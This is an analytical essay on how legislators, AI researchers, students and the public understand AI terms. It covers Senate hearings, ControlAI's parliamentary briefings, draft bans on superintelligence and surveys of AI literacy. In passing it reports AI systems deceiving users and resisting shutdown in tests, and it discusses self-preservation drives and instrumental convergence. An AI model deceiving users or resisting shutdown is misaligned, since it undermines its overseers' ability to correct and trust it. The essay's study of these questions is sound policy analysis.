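Leach analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony, on subjects from general rules for AI to journalism and election deepfakes. Leach looked for recurring claims and sorted passages, each about three lines long, by theme.

She writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but her own list of witnesses supports a weaker claim. Eight of the 21 worked only in the industry, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith. She labels Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus as partly industry, though both are prominent critics of how companies develop AI. William Saunders testified at the last hearing as a former OpenAI employee. Others were professors, publishers and New Hampshire's secretary of state. Still, nobody on the list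 came from a trade union or a group representing people harmed by AI.

Leach found three claims that industry witnesses often made and senators accepted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies should lead it because they promote American values. She argues that all three helped to keep rules weak. The first makes AI's present harms seem acceptable in return for benefits such as a cure for cancer, the second makes it seem pointless to debate a pause, and the third makes strict regulation look unpatriotic if the alternative to American AI is Chinese AI.

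She also argues that senators repeated witnesses' claims without the qualifications. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that its current systems could not yet do so. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, included curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out Altman's qualification, as Fleck would have expected. Leach quotes Senator Dick Durbin as a parallel case, but he kept the qualification, speaking of AI's "potential" and of what drug companies "could" do with it.

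One of the boldest claims came from outside the industry. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned for years about uncontrollable AI, told the senators that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach calculates that this is 222 times the value of the whole US stock market, and notes that Russell did not explain the figure. It seems to come from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. If AI gave everyone in the world a living standard considered respectable in rich countries, it would add about $675 trillion a year to the world's income. At an interest rate of 5%, a permanent income of that size is worth 675 ÷ 0.05 = 13,500 trillion dollars today, or $13.5 quadrillion. A senator who remembers only the total could not tell that it depends on the interest rate, and that at 10% it would be half as much.

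Leach's examples don't establish her view that senators took these claims from the industry. William Dally of NVIDIA told the third hearing that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image months earlier, at the first hearing. Leach also quotes a warning against Chinese-style rules that Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia, gave at the fifth hearing, but Senator Chris Coons had already worried at the first about AI that reinforces the Chinese system. Talk of genies and rivalry with China was common well before 2023, and both sides may have picked it up elsewhere. To show that a phrase passed from witnesses to senators, a researcher would have to date every use of it, including uses outside the hearings.

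Blumenthal told the second hearing that he did not think a pause in AI development would happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law officers. Leach goes too far in reading this as a belief in inevitability that ruled out slowing the technology down, because in September 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of the most capable models to have a licence. She has a better point about the industry's witnesses, who described AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that heavy regulation could stall it. Both can be true if somebody will build it whatever America does. But that depends on how far behind other countries are, which speakers leave out when they say only that the genie is out of the bottle.

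Leach is open about her view that the makers of large AI models oversell them and take too much from everyone else. She set out to examine the industry's influence, did the sorting herself and gives no counts, so we can't use her study to determine how often senators challenged a witness. It does show that senators and witnesses relied on the same few claims, with little evidence for them.

### Briefings in Westminster

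ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, briefs lawmakers directly. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that she gave 140 introductory briefings to British parliamentarians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. She met parliamentarians in person at 126 of them and only their staff at the other 14. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35%, and nearly all the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez leads this work for ControlAI, so she is describing her own campaign, and the report includes no test of what the lawmakers knew before or after the briefings.

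Most of the lawmakers García Martínez briefed knew little about AI beforehand. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she estimates that 80% to 85% were only somewhat familiar with it, which mostly meant that they occasionally used a chatbot, for example for help with a speech. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". A parliamentarian assured her that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop it.

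She quotes similar stories from Washington, told by an American campaigner who writes as Mass_Driver. One member of Congress did not know that people can't simply read off what a language model is doing, and the director of a district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is. Both campaigners want more people to do this work, so they have a reason to remember the worst cases. But the stories fit what we would expect of busy generalists under Collins and Evans's scheme.

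García Martínez writes that British parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to. This is worth explaining in a briefing, because people who think of AI as ordinary software will assume that a programmer can delete the code responsible. She adds that even the foremost experts don't know how to prevent such behaviour. That is fair as a general statement, but a lawmaker who has heard nothing else will not know how to interpret the shutdown tests in which clearer instructions removed the resistance.

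She opens her briefings with the list of people who signed the 2023 extinction statement and lets the lawmaker take in the names ("Oh, there's even Bill Gates"). She then explains how AI works. If she opened by saying that AI could cause human extinction, the lawmaker would ask "How so?", and she doesn't think a policy adviser has the standing to answer convincingly.

Naming the signatories is honest, because they did sign, and it is probably effective. But it gives lawmakers a reason to believe the claim before they understand it, which is how Sperber thinks people come to hold ideas they only partly understand. A lawmaker who later forgets the explanation but remembers the names may be just as convinced as before.

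García Martínez advises other campaigners, "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." She means that campaigners should tell every party the same thing, because lawmakers will notice if the message changes with the audience, though out of context the line sounds like advice to keep things simple. She does advise simplicity in her earlier post, because parliamentarians have to explain to constituents and colleagues why they support a campaign, and they are reluctant to speak about a subject if they can't easily recall the message. She recommends combining clear explanations with short, memorable points.

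Her first example of such a point is "AI is grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, whereas a model's abilities come from training on large amounts of data, and looking inside the trained network reveals little about how it works. The phrase is a fair simplification, though it leaves out how much developers still control by choosing the data, the rewards and the tests. It is more useful than most slogans because a lawmaker who understands it can work out why nobody can find the line of code that makes a model resist shutdown.

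### What a signature shows

ControlAI asks the parliamentarians it briefs to support a written statement. The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then asserts that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Over 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, although staff and MPs who saw the statement early on had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

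By García Martínez's account, going from no supporters to about ten was the hardest stage, because the first signers had no others to join. The number then rose steadily to 40 or 50 as the briefings went on. After that, the campaign began to spread from member to member as supporters introduced their colleagues, and more constituents wrote to their MPs.

The published totals only partly fit this story. By May 2025 she had met about 70 parliamentarians, and about a third of them, or roughly 25, had signed. The total passed 100 around December, a gain of about 11 a month. It had reached 125 by early May 2026, according to lgonza, a forum user who co-wrote an assessment of the campaign, so growth had slowed to about 5 a month. Yet in the meantime García Martínez had written that the message was spreading "faster and faster". The campaign may have shifted its effort, since by then it was also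 working on debates and amendments.

She calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal" that lawmakers understand the issue, care about it and want others to know. A signature does verify that they want others to know, and it is some evidence that they care, especially for the first ten, who risked looking foolish. But it is poor evidence that they understand the issue, because she also gives other reasons for signing, such as seeing that trusted colleagues had signed or hearing from worried constituents.

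lgonza's figures strengthen this doubt. Of the parliamentarians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, 48.5% went on to sign. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings. Even if each had been with a different undecided parliamentarian, they would have produced about 78 signatures, leaving more than 40 signers who were not persuaded in a meeting. Some signed by email, and others in person before their meeting started. They may have read about the subject on their own, but they signed before any briefing.

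The assessment is not independent, as its two authors acknowledge. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group founded by some of ControlAI's staff, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft. They compared the campaign's speed with that of eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which wants a law on climate and nature, recruited 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI recruited at twice that rate with about three people working on Parliament. That is an impressive rate of recruitment, but the authors only counted signatures and did not ask the signers any questions.

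A researcher could ask the four questions about the off switch of parliamentarians who signed after a briefing, others who signed without one, and some who declined to sign. Those who declined matter because a person can understand an argument and still reject it.

Supporters' own words are slightly better evidence than their signatures. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) interviewed Luciana Berger, who is leading the campaign in the House of Lords, where she is a member. She said that companies are racing towards superintelligence although they admit it could threaten humanity's existence, which is accurate and close to the campaign's message. She also said that Britain depends completely on American and Chinese models, and that she wants serious investment in British ones. A signer who fears extinction and another who mainly wants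 national independence could therefore both support the statement, which is how a boundary object works. Ahmed treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel stays closer to the campaign's wording. In an article for PoliticsHome, he describes the signers as "recognising superintelligence as a global and national security threat" and as supporting binding regulations on the most powerful AI. Both phrases follow the campaign's statement almost word for word. We can tell from this where he got the wording, but not how much he knows. He has since taken on the harder job of putting the idea into a bill.

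### Phrases prepared for repetition

Volunteers who lobby American legislators can take the *Meeting Cheat Sheet* with them. It contains the aeroplane comparison, lists of "memorable phrases" and "key stats to drop", and replies to eleven common objections. It also tells volunteers to explain any jargon and to say "I don't know" when they don't know an answer.

On the cheat sheet, the reply to "Just program it safe" includes the statement that the creators "understand ~3%". The figure comes from Amodei, who said on a podcast that "maybe" people now understand 3% of how AI systems work. García Martínez quoted the remark in her 2025 post and kept the "maybe". On the sheet, a chief executive's guess looks like a measurement, although nobody knows how to measure what share of a network people understand. The sheet also describes García Martínez's briefings in Westminster as "congressional".

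Legislators who say that a company's board will stop anything dangerous are told that OpenAI's board "tried to slow down" and lost within days. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back five days later. But the reason it gave was that he had not been consistently candid with it, not that it wanted to slow down. The reply doesn't need the doubtful motive, because the episode shows how little power a board may have regardless of why it acted.

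Prepared replies also make shallow repetition harder to detect. A legislator who asks the obvious follow-up question may get a good answer from a volunteer who knows nothing else. To test whether the volunteer understands the idea, she would have to ask about a case the sheet doesn't cover, such as the program running on two servers.

Companies prepare phrases too. At the first Senate hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM recommended "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. IBM had used the phrase in the title of a 2020 policy paper. The name is clever because it makes the alternatives sound imprecise, but it also has a definite meaning that a senator could ask about. Recommending it means taking a side in the main dispute, because people who fear superintelligence think building it would be dangerous whatever its intended use.

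Most industry lobbying happens out of public view. From official disclosures, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. The comparison with ControlAI is lopsided because ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose, and because talking to companies is part of a minister's job. The counts also don't show what the companies told ministers, so we can't compare their phrases with the campaigners'.

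### Superintelligence as a legal term

British ministers have been slow to define their terms. When a member of the House of Lords asked about powers over superintelligent AI, the government's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), referred to "considerable debate and uncertainty" around AGI and superintelligence and added that the government took the possibility seriously. In a later Lords exchange, reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister said that people were still debating the definition. When somebody asked how the technology department defines "loss of control", the reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), began with the statement that many experts take the possibility seriously. Such answers are reasonable as long as nothing depends on the exact meaning, but a criminal law needs exact definitions because companies have to know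 what they may not build.

Sobel has put his name to two definitions in one year. In March 2026 he proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, his amendment defines superintelligence as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upset international stability.

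In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The campaign group had drafted it with help from a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The new definition, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, covers AI that can seriously damage the country's security because it can neutralise, get round or otherwise defeat "relevant human authorities". The draft text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, lists these authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

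This definition doesn't mention intelligence, so it would cover a program that could only hack, if it hacked well enough to disable the army. It would exclude a machine that surpassed every living scientist but posed no threat to the authorities. The definition also drops the word "autonomously", so it might cover a system that did its damage on human orders.

In his speech introducing the bill, Sobel told Parliament that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right", capable of improving itself, copying itself and resisting attempts to shut it down. The bill's definition mentions none of these abilities. It is based only on what such a machine could do, whereas Sobel described what it might do of its own accord. An MP could therefore support the ban without accepting the argument about shutdown, on the ground that nobody should own a machine that can defeat the police.

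A court could not reasonably wait for an AI system to defeat the army before acting, so the draft also bans earlier steps. It lists four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Anyone who deliberately made an AI system materially better at doing one of these without human direction could go to prison for life, as could anyone who set out to automate AI research.

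Acquiring money and automating AI research closely match two of the subgoals on Bostrom's list. The draft therefore contains much of the theory of instrumental convergence without using the term, and whoever wrote it understood more than the slogan. In practice, though, judges would mostly have to decide whether a model had become better at something like hacking, and they might never need to define superintelligence.

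They probably won't get the chance, because private members' bills rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support Sobel's bill but was considering narrower measures.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have chosen a wider definition. Sanders's office announced their forthcoming bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

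Many researchers use "AGI" to mean AI that merely matches people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, a permanent ban on superintelligence would cover a product that already exists. Supporters who think they are banning a future machine may not have noticed this.

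President Trump has adopted the word for the opposite purpose. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", having complained that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the text of the order and describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's image when 71% of Americans in one poll wanted stricter limits on AI.

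The order's opening section describes today's systems as "not merely artificial intelligence". But its definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives "Super Intelligence" exactly the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in American law. The U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. An email filter that learns to recognise spam fits this definition, so it counts as superintelligent under the order.

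Three invented systems bring out how far the definitions differ.

| Definition | An email filter that learns to recognise spam | A system that matches people at most mental work but can't threaten a state | A program that can only hack, but could put the army and police out of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual meaning among researchers | No | No | No |
| Sobel's amendment | No | No | Only if it acts autonomously, escapes oversight and upsets international stability |
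| Sobel's bill | No | No | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | No | Yes | Only if it could also plan humanity's disempowerment |
| Trump's order | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On the day he signed the order, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the process. The accord is one page long and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The commitments apply to the advanced models companies are already making, so no one has to decide whether a particular model is superintelligent.

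"Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said. Sanders thinks nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence. They disagree about how fast AI should advance, but they also use the word "superintelligence" differently, and they could argue about it for a long time before either noticed.

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American announcement called the two countries' new talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement kept the older term and called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments can easily hold talks under different names, but the difference would make it harder to sign a treaty limiting superintelligence, because inspectors would need to know which systems it covered.

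Some people who draft laws avoid the popular terms. A submission on the UK Parliament's website proposing amendments to a British bill mostly refers to "autonomous or adaptive ML systems" (ML stands for machine learning). It explains that "AI" includes many systems that pose no additional threat. The longer term is more exact but unlikely to catch on with the public.

Somebody has to choose a definition when a law is drafted, but it may not be the politician who gives the speech, and the definition may not settle anything. Trump's order postpones the choice by using an existing definition. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the president's science adviser has 60 days (until 28 November 2026) to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" and assess whether it should replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence.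 If he wants to exclude spam filters, he will have to say how capable a system must be to count as superintelligent.

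## What AI researchers, students and the public know when tested

Quoting a phrase or signing a statement shows what people are willing to say, but finding out what they know requires asking them, and the results depend on the question. Researchers can ask whether people have heard of a term or think they understand it, or they can test them with a question that only people who understand the term are likely to answer correctly.

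Survey reports can confuse having heard about AI with knowing about it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 American adults how much they had heard or read about AI, and 96% answered at least "a little". The accompanying text reports that 96% say they "know at least a little about AI", but people can hear a lot about a subject, such as inflation, without being able to explain it.

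### Knowing the fact but not the word

In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 American adults all three kinds of question about "hallucination", the usual word for a model's fluent but false statements. In the survey, conducted in October 2025, 46.6% agreed that they had heard people say AI can "hallucinate" or make things up, and 39.7% agreed that they knew what people meant by it. Everyone also gave an opinion on five factual statements.

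| Statement | Right | Neither agreed nor disagreed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI might be wrong even when its answer is definitive (true) | 74% | 20% | 5% |
| AI never makes things up if it is connected to the internet (false) | 68% | 24% | 9% |
| AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question (true) | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| AI always tells the truth if the prompt is well written (false) | 51% | 31% | 18% |
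| AI only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way (false) | 49% | 36% | 15% |

About two-thirds of people knew that AI gets facts wrong, but fewer than half said they had heard anyone talk about it, which is the opposite of shallow repetition. Many had presumably found out for themselves, since 53.3% said AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real. A pollster who asked only about the word would have underestimated what they knew.

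Anyone who thinks all machines make mistakes will get the easier statements right, though. The statement about well-written prompts is a better test, because to reject it people need some idea that the errors come from the model and not from careless users. Only half rejected it. Some people also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which would help them with the true statements and hurt them with the false ones.

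On the question about having heard of hallucination, someone who has often heard that AI makes things up, but has never heard the word "hallucination", could honestly agree. Almost a quarter of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, and it is hard to know what they meant.

In the same survey, 41.5% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and a third disagreed. García Martínez encountered the same belief among British parliamentarians.

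### Which terms AI researchers recognise

Field sent his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated how well they knew several concepts, on a scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". The concepts included *scalable oversight*, which means ways of supervising AI systems that have become more capable than their supervisors, and *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed. The middle column below shows what remains after subtracting the figures Field reports from the total.

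| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it, and probably more, because the first column combines people who had heard of the term with people who hadn't. Pew's text made the opposite error by describing people who had heard of something as knowing about it. The error in the abstract was made by the researcher who designed the questions, not by a journalist summarizing his work. Most people who cite the survey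 will read the abstract first, and anyone who quotes this figure accurately will repeat the error.

Field didn't ask anyone to define a term, so even the right-hand column shows only what people claimed to know. He could easily have checked those claims by adding an invented concept to the list and counting how many experts said they knew it well.

Researchers can know an idea without recognising its name. Field also asked about ordinary machine-learning terms, and 43% of respondents had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization". The term means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data, which is roughly what most people who train a model are doing. Similarly, a researcher who has never met the term "instrumental convergence" may have worked out the argument alone, since it is simple enough that Omohundro's nephew could follow it at the age of nine.

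This may explain why 51% of the experts agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI. Only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, the theory that predicts such drives. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of the experts expected self-preservation but had at most heard of the theory. They may know the argument by another name, or they may have picked up the conclusion from films.

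The statement they agreed with, that self-preservation and control drives "will spontaneously emerge", is also a poor test of the theory. Bostrom disliked the word "drive", so a careful reader of his work has a reason to disagree. Field's results hint at this. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 3.71 on this statement and academics 3.35. The two groups differed much more on "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", where safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93.

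However, only seven safety researchers seem to have answered, judging by their averages, which are all multiples of one-seventh (1.29, for example, is 9/7 rounded). Most came from the fellowship programme through which Field ran the survey. They were also somewhat less familiar than the others with machine-learning concepts, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another.

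### Does scepticism come from ignorance?

Field thinks scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The experts who knew the safety concepts better were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest.

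These gaps are based on small numbers of people. About 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so 15% of them is four people. Chance could easily have produced the gap between 29% and 41%. Field also reports a correlation of −0.23, on a scale from −1 to 1, between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated. Squaring that gives 0.05, so familiarity is associated with only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Field exaggerates this relationship in his conclusion when he says that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern.

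Even if the link is real, it could run the other way, because people who are worried about something read about it. Anyone worried enough to take a job in AI safety will learn its vocabulary within weeks. The seven people in that profession averaged 1.29, so none of them can have agreed that we can always turn AI off. If all seven were among the 26 who knew scalable oversight, then four of the other 19 agreed, and leaving out the seven raises the share who agreed from 15% to 21%. That is still well below 41%, but the gap is almost a quarter smaller.

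The low response rate may also have skewed the results. Researchers who had read the arguments and thought them silly had little reason to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey about them. If most of them didn't respond, the survey would contain too few well-informed sceptics, and researchers who knew more would seem more worried even if that isn't true of researchers in general. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

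Field's explanation also fits poorly with AI Impacts' much larger surveys, in which respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else. And when Field had his own respondents read a short text about AI, their views barely changed.

Respondents' written comments may be the best evidence of why they disagree. One argued that intelligence and autonomy are "orthogonal", and that current language models have no objectives of their own. This person knows the argument about the off switch but rejects its first premise, that the system has a goal. Another said the leading misconception is that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate us "like many movies". Safety researchers reject that idea too, so this sceptic may never have encountered the argument they do make. Field's explanation fits the second respondent much better than the first, but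 he published too few comments to show which kind of respondent is more common.

It isn't clear who counts as a sceptic. In the survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because newspapers can exaggerate a real danger.

### Students explain why chatbots make things up

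An open question shows more about what students know than a rating does. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students, "Do you know why LLMs hallucinate? Discuss!" (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) Fifty-two answered, though nine of them said they weren't sure. Five said they didn't know, and six left the question blank.

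Most of the explanations for hallucination concerned how models generate text, and more than 40% of these mentioned that models predict the next word from statistical patterns, which is correct but incomplete. Some students thought a model looks up answers in a database and invents something when it finds nothing. One wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data". Others suspected a bug in the code, and one thought hallucination happens "when tokens get very large" (tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and they don't grow). The abstract says "many" students pictured a database, but the results section says only "some" and gives no count.

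Students who think of a language model as a database will expect hallucination to disappear once the data are complete, and will trust the model on any well-documented subject. These are bad predictions because a false sentence can be made of very likely words. Training adjusts a huge quantity of numbers until likely words get high scores, rather than storing facts for the model to look up. Shoufan and Esmaeil are perhaps a little too critical of students who blamed gaps in the training data, since models do tend to make more mistakes about subjects that rarely appear in it.

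A student can correctly say "It only predicts the next word" without being able to explain why a system that only predicts words is so often right. One student found the explanation "upon doing some research", and any of them could have asked a chatbot. Asking students why a chatbot is more likely to invent a journal reference than to get the capital of France wrong would help show whether they understand the mechanism. Thousands of texts name Paris as the capital, so "Paris" gets a very high score. A reference has a standard form that is easy to imitate, but the details of any particular one may appear only a few times in the training text. The students had often met this problem, since nearly a quarter of their complaints about hallucination concerned incorrect or non-existent sources.

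Students who knew about hallucinations didn't always check for them. Several warned that AI sounds convincing when it is wrong. Yet when Shoufan and Esmaeil asked how they spot hallucinations, more than half of the comments described an impression, for example that an answer "doesn't make sense". Of the comments that described checking, 30% involved returning to the same model, sometimes to ask how confident it was. Shoufan and Esmaeil also cite a study by Zhou and others that tested how well medical trainees detect AI hallucinations. The trainees were accurate 55% of the time, and 44% in complex cases.

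### When the risk has no label

People who have learned a phrase without the idea behind it should recognise a danger when it is named in a survey but miss it when it isn't. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, tested something like this with 139 students at an American university, most of them studying computer science or data science. The students rated their concern about 12 named risks, such as "privacy/data security", from 1 to 5. They also rated the risk in ten short descriptions of AI products that didn't name any danger.

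The students' concern averaged 3.70 for the named risks and 2.98 for the products (Yu and colleagues also give 3.10 for the products). Privacy averaged 3.98 as a named risk, but a smart-home assistant that learns its user's habits averaged 3.14. The gap was wider for psychological harm, which averaged 3.63 as a named risk, compared with 2.38 for an assistant that manages people's tasks and routines. Yu and colleagues conclude that the students' knowledge of risks "does not fully transfer" to realistic cases.

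That may be true, but these numbers don't show it, because the product ratings have no right answers. A student who worries a lot about governments and data thieves can reasonably consider a smart-home assistant a minor privacy risk. The questions also differed, since one asked how concerned the students were and the other asked how risky a product seemed. A fairer test would give two randomly assigned groups the same product description, name the danger for only one of them, and compare the ratings. An even better test would ask students what could go wrong and compare their answers with a list drawn up in advance.

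Students in computer science and data science worried more about the named risks than the 23 students from other fields, but they rated the products about equally risky overall and were keener to adopt them. For AI surveillance of public places, the average risk rating was 3.74 among students from other fields, 2.88 among computer science students and 2.63 among data science students. Yu and colleagues suspect that the technical students were overconfident. Those students might also have had a better idea of what such systems can't do, and the survey results fit either explanation.

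### Do people know how much they know?

People's ratings of their own AI knowledge do not always match their test scores. In *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (Hosseini, 2026), 13 students in a database course rated their AI literacy on six questions, then answered five multiple-choice questions on topics such as tokens, prompts and how developers adapt a model to a new task. Students who rated themselves higher tended to score lower (correlation −0.39).

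This is weak evidence. The p-value was about 0.21, so if self-ratings and scores were unrelated, a class this small would still produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in five. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.2. Hosseini would have needed about 50 students to detect a correlation of this size reliably. He reports that the result isn't statistically significant, but claims in his introduction to "identify systematic misalignment" between perceived and measured ability.

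Even a strong negative correlation wouldn't confirm Hosseini's tentative interpretation that students overrate themselves. If everyone in a class got at least four out of five questions right and the best students were the most modest, the correlation would be negative even though nobody had overestimated anything. To find overconfidence, a researcher has to ask people to predict their own scores and compare the predictions with the results.

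National polls suggest that people judge their own knowledge of AI more accurately, at least when compared by age group. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), over half of Americans aged 55 and over said they had only a basic understanding of AI, and younger people were more likely to claim a working or advanced knowledge. YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans what "LLM" stands for and told them not to look it up. Among Gen Z, 60% got it right, compared with 18% of baby boomers. This matches the age pattern in the self-ratings, but the two surveys questioned different people, and the match doesn't show that any one young person's self-rating is accurate.

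### What the public notices and misses

In a YouGov survey, 34% of respondents knew that LLM stands for "large language model", 48% weren't sure, and the remaining 18% must have got it wrong. Even among people who use AI every day, only 41% knew. Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist whom YouGov interviewed about the survey, rightly said that people don't need to know what the letters stand for to use an LLM. Knowing them also doesn't show that someone understands how the model works, since a person could answer correctly and still believe that it looks everything up in a database. The same survey asked people to rank five kinds of animal by how "AI-like" they are, and half put llamas last, although Meta named a well-known family of language models after them.

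YouGov's write-up is another example of a summary misstating a survey. One heading states that more than four in five Americans use AI every day, but according to the text below it, 81% have used AI at some point and 18% use it daily.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) tested understanding better in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* by asking people about particular failures. They invented a chatbot called Waso and wrote 24 short scenarios in which it goes wrong. In one, you ask about a property line dispute, and Waso cites a non-existent law that entitles you to move your fence two feet. In another, you ask about a current event, and Waso replies with long excerpts from a paywalled news article. Eight experts judged which kind of failure each scenario illustrated, and the researchers then gave scenarios to 960 Americans.

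Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's answer, such as the invented law, but often unaware of those that begin earlier, when developers collect and use data they perhaps shouldn't have. Li and colleagues conclude that people can be good at using these systems while knowing little about how companies make them. We should probably expect this if people learn about AI mainly by using it. The finding also suggests that the public will be slow to notice the problems that worry safety researchers most, because a model that has learned the wrong goal may give good answers for a long time.

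Using an invented chatbot was sensible, because participants' opinions of ChatGPT might otherwise have affected their answers. But the experts' judgements are not a definitive answer key. They led the researchers to move two scenarios into different categories, and four others could plausibly illustrate more than one failure, so a participant who disagreed with the official answer wasn't necessarily wrong.

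Most polls don't test what people know about AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans in March 2026 to rate their own knowledge, and 14% said they knew a great deal about AI and 31% a good amount. Even questions about how much people have heard are less reliable than they look. The Annenberg Public Policy Center put one such question to mostly the same people in the spring and summer of 2026. According to its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), the share who had heard "a great deal" or "a lot" went from 45% to 43%, and individuals' answers in the two surveys correlated at only 0.56. Nobody can have heard less about AI by July than by March, so people's answers must also depend on their mood or on how much they think everyone else has heard.

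Attitude polls can avoid unfamiliar words by describing the technology instead. The Future of Life Institute found that 49% of Americans expect superhuman AI within five years, but that doesn't show whether they would recognise the word "superintelligence" or agree with Senator Sanders about which machines it covers. A pollster could find out by describing a few systems, such as a spam filter and a program that matches people at most mental work, and asking which are superintelligent. Lawmakers would be worth asking too, since some are trying to ban superintelligence. YouGov and Pew don't report separate results for lawmakers or journalists, so we can't use their polls to compare either group's knowledge with the public's.

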